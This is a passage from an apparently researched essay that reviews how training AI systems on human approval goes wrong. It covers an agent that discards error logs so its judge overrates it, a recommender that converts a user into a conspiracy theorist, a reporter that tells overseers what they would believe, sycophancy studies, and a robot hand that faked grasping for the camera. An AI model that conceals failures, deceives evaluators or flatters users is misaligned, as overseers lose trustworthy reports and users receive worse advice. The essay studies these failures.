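- **Deceptive inflation:** the judge overestimates more than under the reference policy, and the perceived return is higher.
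- **Overjustification:** the judge underestimates less than under the reference policy, but the true return is lower.

Overjustification is the less obvious failure, because the judge ends up better informed. Lang and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student who meets an advisor for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in fifteen minutes but spends the whole hour on it. The advisor learns more about the work, but the work suffers because they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

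The main theorem compares a policy $\pi^*$ that is best by true return but not by perceived return with a policy $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ that is best by perceived return but not by true return. If observations are deterministic, $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to $\pi^*$. The reason is mostly bookkeeping, since the definitions imply that

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi)$$

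Going from $\pi^*$ to $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ lowers $J$ and raises $J_{\text{obs}}$. This can happen only if overestimation grows or underestimation shrinks. If overestimation grows, the policy meets the definition of deceptive inflation, because $J_{\text{obs}}$ has also risen. If underestimation shrinks, the policy meets the definition of overjustification, because $J$ has also fallen. The theorem therefore describes how RLHF goes wrong when it selects the wrong policy, but not how often that happens or how far $J$ falls.

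One of their examples shows both failures. An agent has to install graphics drivers and then a package called CUDA. The drivers are worth 1 and CUDA is worth another 10, but a failed attempt at CUDA subtracts 5. The agent can also run the installation with an option that discards error messages. A failed attempt then subtracts 6, because the judge would object to the concealment if they knew of it. The judge sees only the log, and a hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers.

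| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True return, even odds | Perceived return, even odds | True return, long odds | Perceived return, long odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and discards errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and a judge who sees a log that mentions only the drivers thinks there is a 50% chance that it hides a failure. The best policy is to try CUDA with normal logging. But a visible failure gives a total of −4, while the judge estimates −2 for a log that mentions only the drivers, the average of 1 for stopping and −5 for a hidden failure. Discarding errors therefore raises the perceived return from 3.5 to 4.5 but lowers the true return to 3. RLHF selects the policy that discards errors, which is an example of deceptive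 inflation.

More suspicion would help this judge. If they thought that a bare log hid a failure more than five times in six, RLHF would choose normal logging over discarding errors. When the installation works only one time in ten, however, the agent should stop after the drivers. A judge who is 90% sure that a bare log hides a failure rates stopping at −4.4. RLHF then picks the open attempt, a case of overjustification, because the attempt usually fails but leaves a log that the judge cannot mistake for concealment. No other level of suspicion would produce the right policy here, because stopping leaves the same log as a hidden failure, while an attempt with errors discarded also has some chance of success and so always looks better than stopping.

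If developers knew exactly what the judge believes on seeing each log, they could correct for what the judge can't see by fitting the reward model to the believed events instead of the actual ones. Lang and colleagues tried this in four versions of their toy tasks, with a simulated judge. Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of them. The corrected method found it in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed in the fourth version, the CUDA task with even odds. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent discarded errors, so no number of comparisons can reveal how much the judge would mind the discarding when the installation succeeds. Developers would also need to know the beliefs of real judges, which differ from person to person.

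These failures depend on both hidden information and a judge whose beliefs about a log stay the same while training changes the agent that writes it. If the judge instead knew the agent's policy and reasoned perfectly about it, perceived and true returns would agree on average even if the judge saw nothing, because the judge could work out how well such a policy usually does. A real reviewer probably falls somewhere in between, and will start to distrust bare logs after discovering a few hidden failures.

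### A judge whose wishes change

In that model, the agent can't change what the judge wants. But an output can affect a score in two ways. It can bring about an outcome, which the judge observes and scores, or it can change the judge's beliefs, mood or wishes so that they give the same outcome a different score. Nobody can tell from the score alone which effect raised it, so training on the score can strengthen either one.

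Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the standard mathematical model of sequential decisions to include the system's influence on the person judging it. In their model, the reward $R_\theta$ depends on the person's cognitive state $\theta$, which covers anything that affects how they evaluate an action. Each action by the system can change $\theta$ as well as the world.

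In Carroll and colleagues' simplest example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob doesn't want to see them, and rates the first at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later one at +100. Suppose the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives as he sees each item. After three items the total is +100, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained with reinforcement learning have roughly this objective, since these systems add up clicks and other engagement as it happens.

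The rule that the system should do what Bob wants doesn't determine what it should show him, because his wishes change. Before the change, he wants it never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he later becomes a believer. Afterwards, he wants it always to show them, even if he later stops believing. No policy is best by both standards, and Carroll and colleagues call such cases normatively ambiguous. Nothing in the model's numbers justifies siding with the original Bob, though most people will. The same numbers would describe a good teacher if the conspiracy theories were piano lessons that Bob dreads now and will later be glad he took. Deciding whether an influence was legitimate takes a moral judgement about the particular case, which the reward function doesn't contain.

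Scoring everything by a person's original wishes does not remove the incentive to change those wishes, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he does nothing about it. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into poetry. Becoming a poet makes him hate being one, but the assistant will keep him there because his earlier self would have approved. Scoring by original wishes can also lock people into their old views. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the developers recorded his preferences, and he later lost interest, the system would work to bring him back.

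Using the person's final judgement is riskier still, because the system then only has to satisfy the person as they are after it has influenced them. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to RLHF, in which annotators compare answers after reading them. By the time annotators choose, flattery or omissions in an answer may already have swayed them.

A shorter planning horizon helps only in part. A system that looks one step ahead will leave Bob alone, because showing the first item lowers its reward by 100 and the gains come later. Many RLHF methods do something like this, since they treat prompts as independent of each other, as Liu and colleagues explain. But some influence raises reward immediately. Clickbait gets a click now and makes users trust the recommendations less later, and a system with a short horizon ignores that later loss of trust. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring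 longer horizons. However, a longer horizon also gives the system a reason to influence people in ways that take time. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases in which the person can change only once and can't change back. If the system can earn a higher average reward from the changed person than it could ever earn from the original one, then with a long enough horizon every optimal policy changes them.

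"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight possible objectives and finds that each either leaves room for undesirable influence or rules out too much. One of the most cautious allows a policy only if every version of the person that the system could produce would like it at least as much as having the system do nothing. This permits teaching that every version would welcome. In the paper's example of a user called Bob, it permits only doing nothing, because the two versions of him disagree about every other policy.

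The system has an incentive to convert Bob only if it can change him and its objective counts the changed Bob's ratings. The incentive also depends on adding the ratings of different selves as if they used the same scale. Carroll and colleagues chose the values of 100 themselves, and if the converted Bob were only mildly pleased by each new theory, the system would need a much longer horizon to recover its initial loss. The ambiguity about which Bob to please is harder to avoid, because it arises whenever two selves disagree about what the system should do, even if their ratings are never added.

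### Answers that nobody reads

A system that is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer can't gain by influencing a reader. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) used this idea in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* to design what they called a counterfactual oracle. They assumed that the oracle can only answer questions, that it is arbitrarily intelligent, and that at least one of its possible answers would get its readers to release it.

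Someone asks the oracle to predict a quantity $F$, such as a company's profit next quarter, and it outputs a number $o$. A random event then decides what happens to the answer. Usually the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only afterwards do people read the answer. Occasionally there is an erasure, in which case nobody ever reads it. An automated system waits to see the true value of $F$ and scores the answer against it. With $I_E$ equal to 1 for an erasure and 0 otherwise, the reward is

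$$R = I_E \times S(F, o)$$

where $S$ is a proper scoring rule, meaning a rule under which the best answer is the true expected value. Minus the squared error, $-(F-o)^2$, is one such rule. The oracle can affect its reward only in erasures, and there $F$ can't depend on an answer that no one has seen. Its best answer is therefore the value of $F$ to be expected if nobody reads the prediction. People can still use the answers they do read, because the oracle has to choose each one before it can know whether there will be an erasure.

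This prevents the output from affecting the score by influencing the reader. The oracle gets no score for an answer that would persuade people to release it, or for the fatal prognosis in Yudkowsky's example of the patient. An unread report cannot drive anyone to despair, so the oracle has to predict the ordinary course of the disease.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies whose profits partly depend on what the oracle predicts. Each company makes a fixed natural profit if nobody sees the prediction, but 70% of that profit plus 60% of the predicted figure if the prediction is published. For a company with a natural profit of 6, a forecaster scored on published predictions would do best by predicting 10.5, because the company would then make $0.7\times 6+0.6\times 10.5=10.5$. The prediction would be accurate because publishing it inflated the profit. The counterfactual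 oracle predicts the natural profit of 6. In the experiment, a small neural network trained this way learned to predict natural profits almost perfectly.

The company makes 7.8 once people read the prediction of 6, so the answer is wrong in the world where people use it. The design has this drawback whenever reading an answer changes the outcome, but the drawback is sometimes worth accepting. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks hope to prevent them, so they want to know what would happen without the warning.

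Other drawbacks are harder to accept. Someone must define $F$ so precisely that a machine can check the answer, which excludes most of what people want to know from a summary. The oracle also learns only when its answer is erased. If developers erase one answer in 100, they need roughly 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training examples. After each erasure, they still need to observe the actual result. To train the oracle on a forecast about the bridge pier, the council would have to build the pier without reading the forecast and wait for a flood. It couldn't ask another oracle the same question in the meantime, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict what happens when people read the other's answer.

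*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the world model the system uses for planning. In both versions, the guarantee relies on the answer having no other way to affect the reward. It would have one if the oracle could tamper with the checker or if the reward carried over from one question to the next.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a low-bandwidth oracle, which must choose its answers from a short list, such as yes or no. This limits how much it can persuade anyone, but people read its answers before it gets its reward. If it predicts that a certain share will rise the most, the prediction can still come true because investors believe it.

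### When optimisation increases agreement

RLHF can't use the counterfactual design, because its score consists of readers' reactions. Whether training makes those reactions a worse guide to outcomes depends on what judges reward and what the model already tends to write. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) give an exact condition for one kind of failure. They study prompts that imply a false belief, such as "I think the answer is X", and count a response as sycophantic if it endorses that belief. More generally, sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

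The analysis starts from the usual RLHF objective, which is average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If training reaches the exact optimum, the new probability of each response is proportional to its old probability multiplied by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the response's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of optimisation (a weaker penalty means a larger $\beta$). This idealised training shifts probability towards responses with high rewards, but adds none that the starting model could not already produce.

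Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's responses that agree with the false belief. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the agreeing responses, $m_0$ its average over the correcting ones and $Z$ its average over all of them. Then

$$\text{change in the share that agrees} = \frac{p(1-p)}{Z}\,(m_1 - m_0)$$

Sycophancy on a prompt therefore increases exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. Suppose the model agrees 20% of the time, and every agreeing response has a reward of 1 and every correcting one 0. With $\beta=1$, the share of agreeing responses rises to 40%, and with $\beta=2$ to 65%. If a model almost never agrees with a false belief, $p(1-p)$ is small, so moderate optimisation changes the model little because training has few agreeing responses to promote.

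When optimisation is weak, only the average rewards matter, and agreement increases if agreeing responses have the higher average. When it is strong, a few extreme rewards can decide the result. Suppose that every correcting response has a reward of 1, while 99% of agreeing responses have a reward of 0 and the other 1% have a reward of 10. Agreeing responses then have an average reward of only 0.1. Under weak optimisation ($\beta=0.1$), the share of responses that agree falls from 20% to 19%. Under strong optimisation ($\beta=1$), it rises to 95%, almost entirely because of responses that the starting model wrote once in 500 tries. The persuasive bridge plan was selected in a similar way, but by comparing thousands of candidates instead of shifting probabilities. Shapira and colleagues prove a matching result for best-of-$N$ selection, in which the system writes $N$ answers and returns the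 one with the highest reward.

They then trace the reward gap back to the people who supplied the comparisons. For each pair of an agreeing and a correcting response, they convert the probability that annotators prefer the agreeing one to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to its complement. If the standard preference formula fits the annotators exactly, a positive average of these log-odds means that the reward model gives agreement the higher average reward. If the fit is only approximate, the average has to exceed an allowance for the error.

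A few corrections that nearly everyone finds convincing can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement, so counting which side wins more often is not enough to tell which one the reward model scores higher on average. Suppose annotators prefer the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and in the tenth they prefer a superb correction 99.9% of the time. Agreement wins most comparisons, but the average log-odds in favour of agreement are about −0.33, so the reward model scores correction higher on average.

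Annotators may favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the false belief expressed in the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person is the most likely to hold the misconception. If so, training on users' thumbs-up ratings would lead to more sycophancy than training on independent annotators' ratings.

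To measure how common the reward gap is, they took factual questions, added a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", and instructed a model to write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. As expected from the gap, best-of-$N$ selection with larger values of $N$ increased sycophancy on these prompts and reduced it on the others. The instructed responses may differ from those a model would write unprompted, so the 30 to 40% figure is a rough guide to how often the reward would favour agreement in ordinary training.

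Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to training that stops the increase. It subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of every response that endorses a false belief, and for a single prompt that amount is

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

This prevents training from adding sycophancy but doesn't remove what the starting model already had. It also requires a detector that can recognise agreement with a false belief during training, and strong optimisation may exploit that detector's mistakes too.

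The theorem depends on a link between reward and agreement among the responses the starting model already produces. Optimisation amplifies that link but doesn't create it. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, so real training may not follow the formula. Their result also covers only beliefs that someone has identified as false. In the bridge example, someone would have to know that the gravel is dangerous before they could count a reassuring summary as sycophantic.

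### The human simulator

Judges who can't see what happened could ask the system. Lang and colleagues mention this as a way to bring RLHF closer to full observation. But it is difficult to train a system to answer with what it has worked out rather than what the judge would conclude. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, described this problem in 2021 in *Eliciting latent knowledge*.

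ARC imagined a model that predicts what cameras will record after a sequence of actions. Some actions tamper with the cameras, so the footage looks fine whatever is happening. To predict the footage correctly, the model may have to represent the tampering internally, even though no viewer could detect it. In the bridge example, the model would predict the footage from a camera pointed at the pier. One maintenance plan repairs the pier, and another leaves the camera showing an old image of it. The model predicts the same footage for both plans, but for different reasons.

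The developers now train a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the pier sound?" They use cases where people can tell what happened, and reward the reporter for giving the answers people give. They hope to get a direct translator, which finds the relevant fact in the predictor's state and puts it into human terms. But they may get a human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage and reports that. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC's call for solutions, describes the simulator as translating only the observations and then filling in the rest with a person's own model of the world.

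An honest translator and a human simulator give the same answers to training questions that people answer correctly, so they get the same score. They differ only when the footage would fool a person, and in those cases the developers don't know the right answer. More questions of the same kind therefore won't separate the two. In *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, Astral Codex Ten compares the choice between them to a coin flip. Mistakes in the training data favour the human simulator. If people answered 2% of the questions wrongly, an honest translator would lose points on those questions, while a perfect human simulator would reproduce the mistakes and lose none.

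ARC then offered prizes for training methods that would rule out the human simulator. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's state changes, because a human simulator uses only the part of that state that shows up in the footage. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. The reporter could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible given the footage. Its answers would then vary with the state without containing any more of what the predictor has inferred. A preference for simple or fast reporters doesn't necessarily help either, since a human simulator may be simpler and faster than a translator.

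These arguments assume that people's beliefs are the only source of training answers, and that nothing else in training favours translation. They don't show that an ordinary training run would produce a human simulator. ARC was looking for methods that work in the worst case, so one conceivable bad reporter was enough to reject a proposal. A translator could be easier to learn in practice, especially where the predictor represents the world in much the same terms as people do.

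In the CUDA example with even odds, the agent that discards errors has a record of every failed installation. If asked for the total return after a failure, a direct translator would answer −5 and a human simulator would answer −2, which is the judge's own estimate from the log.

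## Studies of what people approve

The mathematical models assume that judges make mistakes. Researchers can measure those mistakes without training a system, by showing people answers of known quality and recording which ones they approve. Establishing the quality is the difficult part. Researchers can look up the answer to a factual question, but for advice about a quarrel between friends they have to settle for a crowd's verdict or for what the person seeking advice intends to do next.

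### Convincing falsehoods

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind. They collected 266 misconceptions, from easy ones such as "climate change is a hoax" to harder ones such as "the sun is yellow when viewed from space". For each, a language model wrote one paragraph refuting the claim and another defending it. For the defence, the researchers prompted the model to deceive readers subtly and kept whichever of 4,096 attempts a reward model scored highest.

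Crowdworkers then read a user's message stating the misconception, along with both paragraphs, and picked the better reply. Five people judged each pair and were told not to look anything up. They tended to prefer the refutation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model behind Claude 2, a chatbot that Anthropic released in 2023, on the same choice. It scored the deceptive paragraph above a bare denial, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time, partly because a bare denial offers a reader so little. When the truthful reply explained the mistake, the reward model usually scored it higher than the deception, but for the hardest eighth of the misconceptions the deception scored higher 45% of the time. This second result is more worrying, though it covers only about 33 claims, and they warned that some of their misconceptions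 might be true.

The crowdworkers may not have held the beliefs in question, so the experiment tested whether they could tell a good argument for a falsehood from a good argument for the truth, not whether people like hearing that they are right.

### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, looked at tone. They had five language models summarise news articles, describe products and explain how to do things. A hidden instruction asked for either a cautious, uncertain tone or an authoritative, persuasive one. One group of crowdworkers rated the answers from 1 to 5, and another marked errors. The authors also checked 300 answers carefully themselves, to estimate the true error rates. Leaving out refusals, they found:

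| Tone requested | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Answers with factual errors, according to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found errors in cautious answers at more than half the rate the authors did, but in authoritative answers at less than a tenth of the authors' rate. The authors checked only about 60 answers in each tone, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three answers and could be chance. The disagreement between the authors and the crowdworkers is much too large to be chance, although the authors concede that their annotations are not strictly unbiased.

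The crowdworkers were instructed to use Wikipedia and Google. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time, the crowdworker had to check both answers for seven kinds of error.

Answers rated as more assertive also tended to get higher ratings for overall quality (a correlation of 0.68). Cautious answers got the lowest quality ratings, even though the authors found the fewest factual errors in them. Part of that penalty may be fair, because telling the model to be cautious raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and a refusal doesn't help someone with a reasonable request.

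### Agreement in preference data

Companies train reward models on ordinary answers, few of them designed to deceive. To find out what people favour in such answers, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public data set in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared the replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and politeness, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that chance by more than about 6%.

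A reply that agrees with the user may be correct, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, separated warranted agreement from unwarranted agreement. A language model judged whether the user's claim was valid and how strongly each reply supported it. On a test set, this grader matched the majority label of three human annotators 92% of the time.

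They then calculated how much more often people chose the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one, as a share of comparisons. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two chatbots. It was only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a set of judgments from annotators in five countries. In all three datasets, the two replies were most often equally agreeable.

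Much of this preference was for agreement with users who were right. On valid factual claims, the difference was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, however, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters judge replies to their own prompts, so this fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people are more biased towards agreement when they wrote the prompt. But the data sets also differ in topics, models and instructions, any of which could explain the result.

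Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that annotators do not generally prefer flattery. They add that a model could learn that agreeing with the user is rewarded, even from data containing many examples of justified agreement.

### Advice about personal conflicts

The most detailed experiments on unwarranted agreement concern personal advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, first measured how often 11 language models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. A 2025 preprint of the work had already reported the same main pattern. They used three collections of text:

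- **Requests for advice (3,027).** Human replies endorsed the person's action 39% of the time. The paper puts the models' rate 48% higher on average, which seems to mean percentage points, since its chart shows each model's difference from the human rate. The models would then have endorsed about 87% of the actions.
- **Posts from r/AmITheAsshole (2,000).** In this Reddit forum, people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose only posts whose authors had lost the vote. The models endorsed the author's behaviour in 51% of cases.
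- **Statements about harmful acts (6,560).** These included lying about having sent documents and forging a supervisor's signature. The models endorsed 47%.

In one case, which The Decoder reprinted, someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was wrong. The top answer on Reddit was that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o answered that it wasn't wrong, praised the person's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park provided no bins.

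The paper's headline figure, that models affirm users 49% more often than people do, depends on which posts were selected and which replies were counted. The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero because of how the researchers selected them, though individual readers may have sided with the poster. The rates also count only replies that clearly endorse or reject the action. For a typical model, that left 885 of the 3,027 advice requests and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements. The models therefore endorsed about half of the harmful acts on which they took a side, but a much smaller share of all the harmful acts.

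Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person whom readers had blamed in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum, without knowing the verdict. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own past for eight turns with a chatbot set up to endorse or criticise their behaviour. The table gives the estimated effect of endorsement compared with criticism, in points on the rating scale (1 to 7 for the first two measures).

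| Measure | Imagined conflict, tone also varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated source also varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |

Participants rated endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to come back for advice. Those who imagined a conflict also wrote a message to the other person. In an exploratory analysis of participants' messages, 75% of people in the criticism group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the endorsement group.

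In the imagined conflicts, participants gave higher ratings to the replies that moved them away from Reddit's verdict, so approval clearly conflicted with the independent standard. The live chats are more realistic but harder to interpret, because the researchers had only the participant's account of the conflict and could not know who had been in the right. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, and a chatbot that criticised them anyway would have given the worse advice. The study also measured only intentions and did not follow up to see whether anybody made peace.

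It also had no neutral condition, because Cheng and colleagues had found that people often took neutral replies as endorsement. The experiments therefore cannot separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism.

### Neutral replies and null results

Several later studies included an assistant between the sycophantic and objective extremes. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants used an ordinary assistant, one of two sycophantic versions or a deliberately objective one. On a five-point scale for respect, the objective version averaged 3.66 and the most sycophantic 4.47. But the ordinary assistant did not differ significantly from either sycophantic version on respect, satisfaction or trust. People may dislike bluntness more than they enjoy extra flattery, or the ordinary assistant may already flatter them enough.

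*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) had people rate replies that ranged from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". They noticed the increase in sycophancy but did not always rate stronger validation as better. A model trained on ratings like these might agree too readily but rarely grovel.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people chose between sycophantic, neutral and challenging systems, and 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, whereas people who picked the challenging system more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

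The same paper reports a null result from a preregistered experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, those who had talked to a sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more than those who had talked to a neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues asked mainly about participants' views of their own conduct, so the two sets of results are compatible. But the null result suggests that a single conversation does narrower damage than Cheng and colleagues' results might imply, at least compared with a neutral system.

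People can be influenced by flattery even when they notice it. Participants in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) easily told highly sycophantic chatbots from mildly sycophantic ones, with average ratings more than two standard deviations apart. But *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) found that novices solving problems with a sycophantic chatbot did not notice when its agreement had led them to rely on it too much. One participant blamed their poor performance on having asked the wrong questions. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated a reply lower if they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgement of the conflict just as much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result for explicit warnings.

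### Political persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured a different reaction, agreement with a political position, and compared it with the accuracy of the models' claims. In three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models argued for positions on 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. A language model with web search then checked 466,769 of the models' claims. On a subset, its accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

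Most of the claims (81%) were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The most persuasive instruction was to use a lot of facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, only 62% of claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under the others.

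The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its accuracy fell further, but it became no more persuasive. The number of claims predicted persuasion, and the false ones seem to be a by-product of producing so many. David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, told Scientific American that a bot has to start "grasping at straws" when it runs out of accurate evidence.

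Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instruction and training makes 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% are inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, with 16% inaccurate. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9, but also about 15.5 accurate ones instead of 4.7. The study could not measure whether persuaded people's new opinions were better than their old ones, because there is no set of correct answers for political positions.

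### Where approval tracks quality

In many tasks, approval is a good guide. Before varying the tone of the answers, Hosking and colleagues had compared overall ratings with separate reports of ten kinds of error in 900 outputs. Six kinds lowered the ratings, and the other four were too rare to matter, each occurring in less than 1% of outputs. Refusals lowered ratings the most, while factual errors and distortions of the source text lowered them much less. To check that people were paying attention, the researchers sometimes showed them an answer to a different request, and people rated it below the proper answer over 97% of the time.

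This pattern is probably because some errors take more effort to check than others. A reader can see at a glance that an answer is off topic or repeats itself, but has to look up a date to know it is wrong. A councillor can tell whether a one-page summary of a bridge plan covers the cost, but not whether the cost is right.

More expertise, time and access to sources should therefore narrow the gap. The authors' careful checks found many errors that hurried crowdworkers had missed. But the authors differed from the crowdworkers in skill, motivation and probably time. None of these experiments varied these factors separately, so they do not show which a developer should pay for first. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained and well-motivated annotators, or combining several people's judgments.

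Better judges help most when the answer contains a detectable mistake. They help less when information is missing, because an adviser who has heard only one side of a quarrel cannot learn the other side by reading more carefully.

### From a preference to a trained model

The formula by Shapira and colleagues implies that training can amplify only falsehoods that a model already writes. Sharma and colleagues put a deceptive paragraph in every pair, but an ordinary model may rarely write such a paragraph.

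They also tested how optimising for reward affects sycophancy, with mixed results. When the Claude 2 reward model picked the best of up to 32 answers, having more answers to choose from made the chosen one less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model repeated such authorship mistakes more often and became more likely to praise work because the user liked it. Some sycophancy was present before that stage began, so human ratings cannot be its only source.

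Another test used answers from a model instructed to deceive. For the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model chose a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, even with 4,096 answers to choose from. In about 25% of cases, none of the answers was truthful, so even a perfect judge would have had to choose a sycophantic one. The reward model therefore chose a sycophantic answer over a truthful one for about half of these misconceptions.

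Hackenburg and colleagues selected replies directly for persuasion. They trained a reward model to predict changes in belief and used it to pick the best of at least 12 replies at each turn. With open-source models, this made conversations 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The drop in accuracy was small, but picking from a dozen replies is a much weaker form of optimisation than a full training run.

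Measuring how training itself affects judges requires comparing outputs from before and after training. Wen and colleagues (2024) made this comparison using the false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that judges accept as correct.

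## Experiments that train systems and test them on human judges

Some years before Wen and colleagues ran their experiment, researchers had trained systems on approval and found that it rewarded the wrong thing. In one early case, from 2017, the trained behaviour fooled the person giving the feedback. In another, from 2020, the behaviour got high scores from the reward model, but people recognised the problem immediately.

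### The robot hand

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained game-playing programs and simulated robots on people's choices between pairs of short clips. (An earlier proposal by Christiano had prompted Armstrong's post on siren worlds.) The system began by moving at random, and every so often a person picked the clip that came closer to the goal. This was an early form of RLHF, applied to movement instead of text.

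Training on human choices worked well on tasks that people can judge by eye. According to OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of one person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, but it produced a less elegant backflip. In the racing game Enduro, people taught the program to drive level with the other cars, although the game's own score rewards overtaking them.

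The post also describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object while a person watched through a camera. Instead, it learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

A flat picture shows little depth, so a hand hovering in front of an object can look the same as a hand holding it, and hovering is probably easier to learn. A person who picks clips that look like grasping will reward both. Lang and colleagues later analysed this situation as partial observability, with a log file instead of a camera image. OpenAI drew thick white lines in the scene to make depth easier for people to judge.

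OpenAI published this as a clip with a few sentences of explanation, and didn't report how often it happened. The example shows that a system trained on approval can learn to exploit a gap in what the judge sees without anyone directing it to. But this gap was easy to close once somebody noticed it, because the judge only needed a better view.

### Summaries that only the reward model liked

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). They judged a summary by how faithfully it conveyed the post to somebody who could read only the summary. Armstrong wanted something similar from a tool's report, but the people comparing these summaries could check them against the post.

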